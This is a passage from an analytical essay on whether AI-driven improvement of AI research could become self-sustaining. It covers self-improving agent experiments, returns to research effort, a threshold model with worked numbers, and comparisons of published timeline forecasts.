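Experiments show that an improved scaffold can also be better at making improvements. In *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, then had the program improve itself. With GPT-4, it got better at improving programs over several rounds, including on kinds of problem it had not practised on. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse. The loop therefore depended on the quality of the language model, which it could not change.

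In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let coding agents edit their own code and kept a growing collection of the results. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. When the original agent had to make all the edits, the final result was worse, so the edited agents had become better editors. That is some evidence of real recursion, but improving a coding agent is a coding task, so skill at coding and skill at improving agents were bound to rise together.

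The experiment took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per round. An edit takes far less time, but the researchers had to test each new agent on many problems to learn whether it was better, so evaluation limited the speed of even this very short loop. Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may find more to improve in a scaffold.

### Returns to research effort

Generation time determines how often a loop can turn. Whether the gains continue depends on how fast research gets harder. Researchers such as Ho and Whitfill measure this by returns to research effort, the number of times a technology's level doubles when the total research done on it doubles.

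In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, and each doubling of software efficiency lets them run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of that total requires twice as much new research as the one before. If r is 1, there are also twice as many researchers to do it, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last.

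| Returns | Time for each doubling of total research, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 per cent longer | Progress slows down |
| 1 | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.32 | 20 per cent shorter | Progress speeds up |
| 2 | 50 per cent shorter | Progress speeds up rapidly |

That is why the threshold is 1. Returns of 1.32 give the same 20 per cent shortening as the earlier example. The same caution applies, because the simplest model has no minimum generation time.

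Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues collected the best-known historical evidence on research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared growth with the number of researchers in several areas, including computer chips, crop yields and medicine, and found that research productivity fell in most of them. By 2014, chipmakers needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

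The chip figures show why a recursive loop need not die out. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling took more researchers than the last, but returns were still about 5, far above the threshold, compared with about a third for the whole US economy. Chip progress never became self-sustaining, because a chip with twice as many transistors did not supply twice as many chip researchers. People did most of the research, and companies had to keep hiring more of them.

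If this history is a guide, the returns that matter vary widely between technologies. Chips are also the closest in the data to a scientific instrument, since computers are research tools and engineers use them to design later chips. X-ray sources have no comparable data series, and their builders drew on particle physics research that nobody counted as X-ray research.

The AI software estimates described earlier fall on both sides of 1. At the lower end of Tadepalli's interval, 0.45, each doubling of research would take 46 per cent longer than the last, and at the upper end, 2.52, it would take 65 per cent less time. The data are therefore compatible with both a loop that fizzles out and one that explodes.

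### Cunningham and colleagues' condition

AI does not yet do all the research, so the simplest model exaggerates the strength of the present loop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for partial help from AI. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

where r is returns to research effort and u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from the past relation between compute and index scores. It implies that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points.

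Suppose researchers achieve such a doubling and r is 1. To keep up the pace, the better model would have to double research effort as well. Cunningham and colleagues calculated from reports by Anthropic's staff that each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, so 4.5 points raise it by only about 48 per cent. That is about 0.56 of a doubling, so the loop has roughly half the strength it needs. On this basis, they concluded in September 2026 that the loop could not yet sustain itself.

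The value of r is less certain than the result suggests. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, and assume that both triple each year. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which lead to very different thresholds if research effort still triples:

| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Returns | Research gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop at the reported gain |
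|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (small models) | 0.37 | 42 per cent | 0.21 |
| 2.5 (leading models) | 0.83 | 18 per cent | 0.47 |
| 3 (pretraining, their choice) | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 0.56 |
| 3.5 (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13 per cent | 0.64 |
| 10 (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 1.18 |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop would already have passed the threshold. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would make the loop weaker in every row. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this implies much faster growth in research effort, but they don't know how much money it represents. Their conclusion is the most likely one given the numbers they chose, but the available data don't rule out the opposite.

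Even a loop above the threshold might stay there only briefly, because AI is better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Improvements can also run into a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up while easy improvements remain and then slows again.

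### Whether later evidence changes the answer

METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before may look like proof that the loop has become self-sustaining. It isn't, because a weaker loop can also double the pace of progress. Let b be the growth rate that outside inputs, such as more staff and computers, would produce alone, and let L be the strength of the loop. The loop adds L times the actual growth rate g, so

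g = b + Lg, and therefore g = b/(1 − L)

With L = 0.5, progress eventually runs twice as fast as outside inputs alone would make it, and then stays at that speed. It would die away if the outside inputs stopped growing, because the loop can sustain itself only when L reaches 1. The present doubling therefore fits a loop about as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough, because AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers in METR's earlier period. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth in that period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

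Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5, which could suggest a stronger loop. But they were describing their own work, and by the task formula used earlier, the doubling might make research as a whole only 8 per cent faster. That would fall short of a threshold of 15 per cent per point even if the models were a single point apart. A doubling of research effort itself would meet that threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points more than Mythos 5.

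The lack of any visible slowdown is more telling. According to thezvi, METR saw no strong diminishing returns and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration, though it may have missed important bottlenecks. The evidence since September makes it more likely that the loop is strengthening, as Cunningham and colleagues had already suspected, but it does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold. A better test would be to hold Anthropic's staff and compute constant and see whether progress kept speeding up, but no leading company is likely to do that voluntarily.

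Chan and Huamani include a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company will soon publish its own analysis of its speed. The analysis could help if it reports the quantities in the formula, especially how much research effort has grown.

### What the main forecasts assume

Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters make different assumptions about the loop. Three of the most cited come from Forethought, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and the AI Futures Project, which is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

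| Forecaster | Returns to research | Generation time | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | High enough for AI to speed up its own progress after it automates coding | No fixed minimum | Limits the gain from extra coding labour |
| Forethought | 0.4 to 3.6, most likely a little above 1 | Falls as training becomes more efficient, but not to zero | Fixed in the software-only case |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Each expert's own view | Each expert's own view | Each expert's own view |

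The **AI Futures Project** published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The forecast, summarised in *Introducing AI 2027*, is that coding agents will substantially speed up AI research in 2027, AI will pass the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence will arrive by early 2028. In one version of the model behind these dates, the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took four months, the task length would become infinite after 40 months.

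That is less absurd than it sounds, since an infinite time horizon need not mean infinite intelligence. For the same reason, the curve alone can't justify a forecast of superintelligence. The scenario needs a second step, in which AI coders speed up research. For that step, the group did allow for limited compute, and assumed that a huge number of fast AI coders would make overall progress only about five times as fast.

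At the end of December 2025, the group moved its forecast dates later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on a report in *The Guardian*, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. thezvi considers the doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and says METR's staff had not expected such an acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The same newsletter quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, which puts nearly full automation at the end of 2027. But that share rose from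 under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in only six months, so the extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

In a November 2026 post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's data would predict. He also notes that recent updates from the leaders of the AI Futures Project again point to a singularity fairly soon.

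Naam's data come from work that people actually needed done, which is an advantage. However, four months is a short period, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not published comparable figures, while METR examined only Anthropic. The companies may differ, or performance on real tasks may be improving more slowly than test scores at both.

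The history of scientific instruments has nothing comparable to the length of task that AI can complete, so it bears on only one part of this forecast. It shows that better tools don't necessarily shorten the next turn of the loop. The X-ray machines took decades mostly because their builders needed money, land and large equipment. The comparison is therefore strongest where AI research needs new data centres and weakest for changes to software.

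In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate what would happen after AI fully automated AI research. They assume that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that returns lie between 0.4 and 3.6. If full automation happens, they see about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years.

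Their model is continuous, so it sets no minimum time for each turn of the loop. In separate work, Daniel Eth and Davidson considered AI that repeatedly makes its own training faster. Ord points out that they did not expect such improvements to continue forever either. A minimum time per turn would matter most for the 20 per cent estimate, because ten years of progress at recent rates could require dozens of turns. If each turn took at least a month, a year would allow no more than 12, and each would have to deliver at least ten months of normal progress on average.

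Better estimates of returns would improve this forecast more than anything else, and history can help a little. The chip figures show that returns well above 1 are possible over several decades. But chip manufacturers never ran short of ideas in that period, and less successful technologies get less study. An average over well-documented successes will therefore probably be too high for a technology picked at random, although AI has been a success so far.

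Burtsev cites a survey of 205 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work) arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. These dates are for AI with abilities across the whole economy, so they don't directly contradict a forecast that AI research will be automated much sooner. An AI that writes excellent training code may still be unable to do many other jobs.

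The survey specifies no common assumption about returns, generation time or compute. One expert may answer 2050 because she expects the loop to fizzle out, and another because he expects AI to be slow to learn office work. The history of instruments could change the first expert's answer but probably not the second's. METR asked more directly about the loop in another survey, run in August 2025 and cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave 8 per cent.

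Burtsev used the 2050 date to show how much AI timelines depend on the loop. He set his model so that AI without feedback would reach general intelligence in 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With a weak loop that never crosses the threshold, general intelligence arrived less than three years sooner, but superintelligence arrived 22 years sooner. With the strongest loop he tried, general intelligence took 4.5 years and superintelligence followed less than six months later. These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody has measured the strength of the feedback he assumed. They also imply that two forecasters can nearly agree on when AI will match people and still disagree by decades on when it will reach superintelligence.
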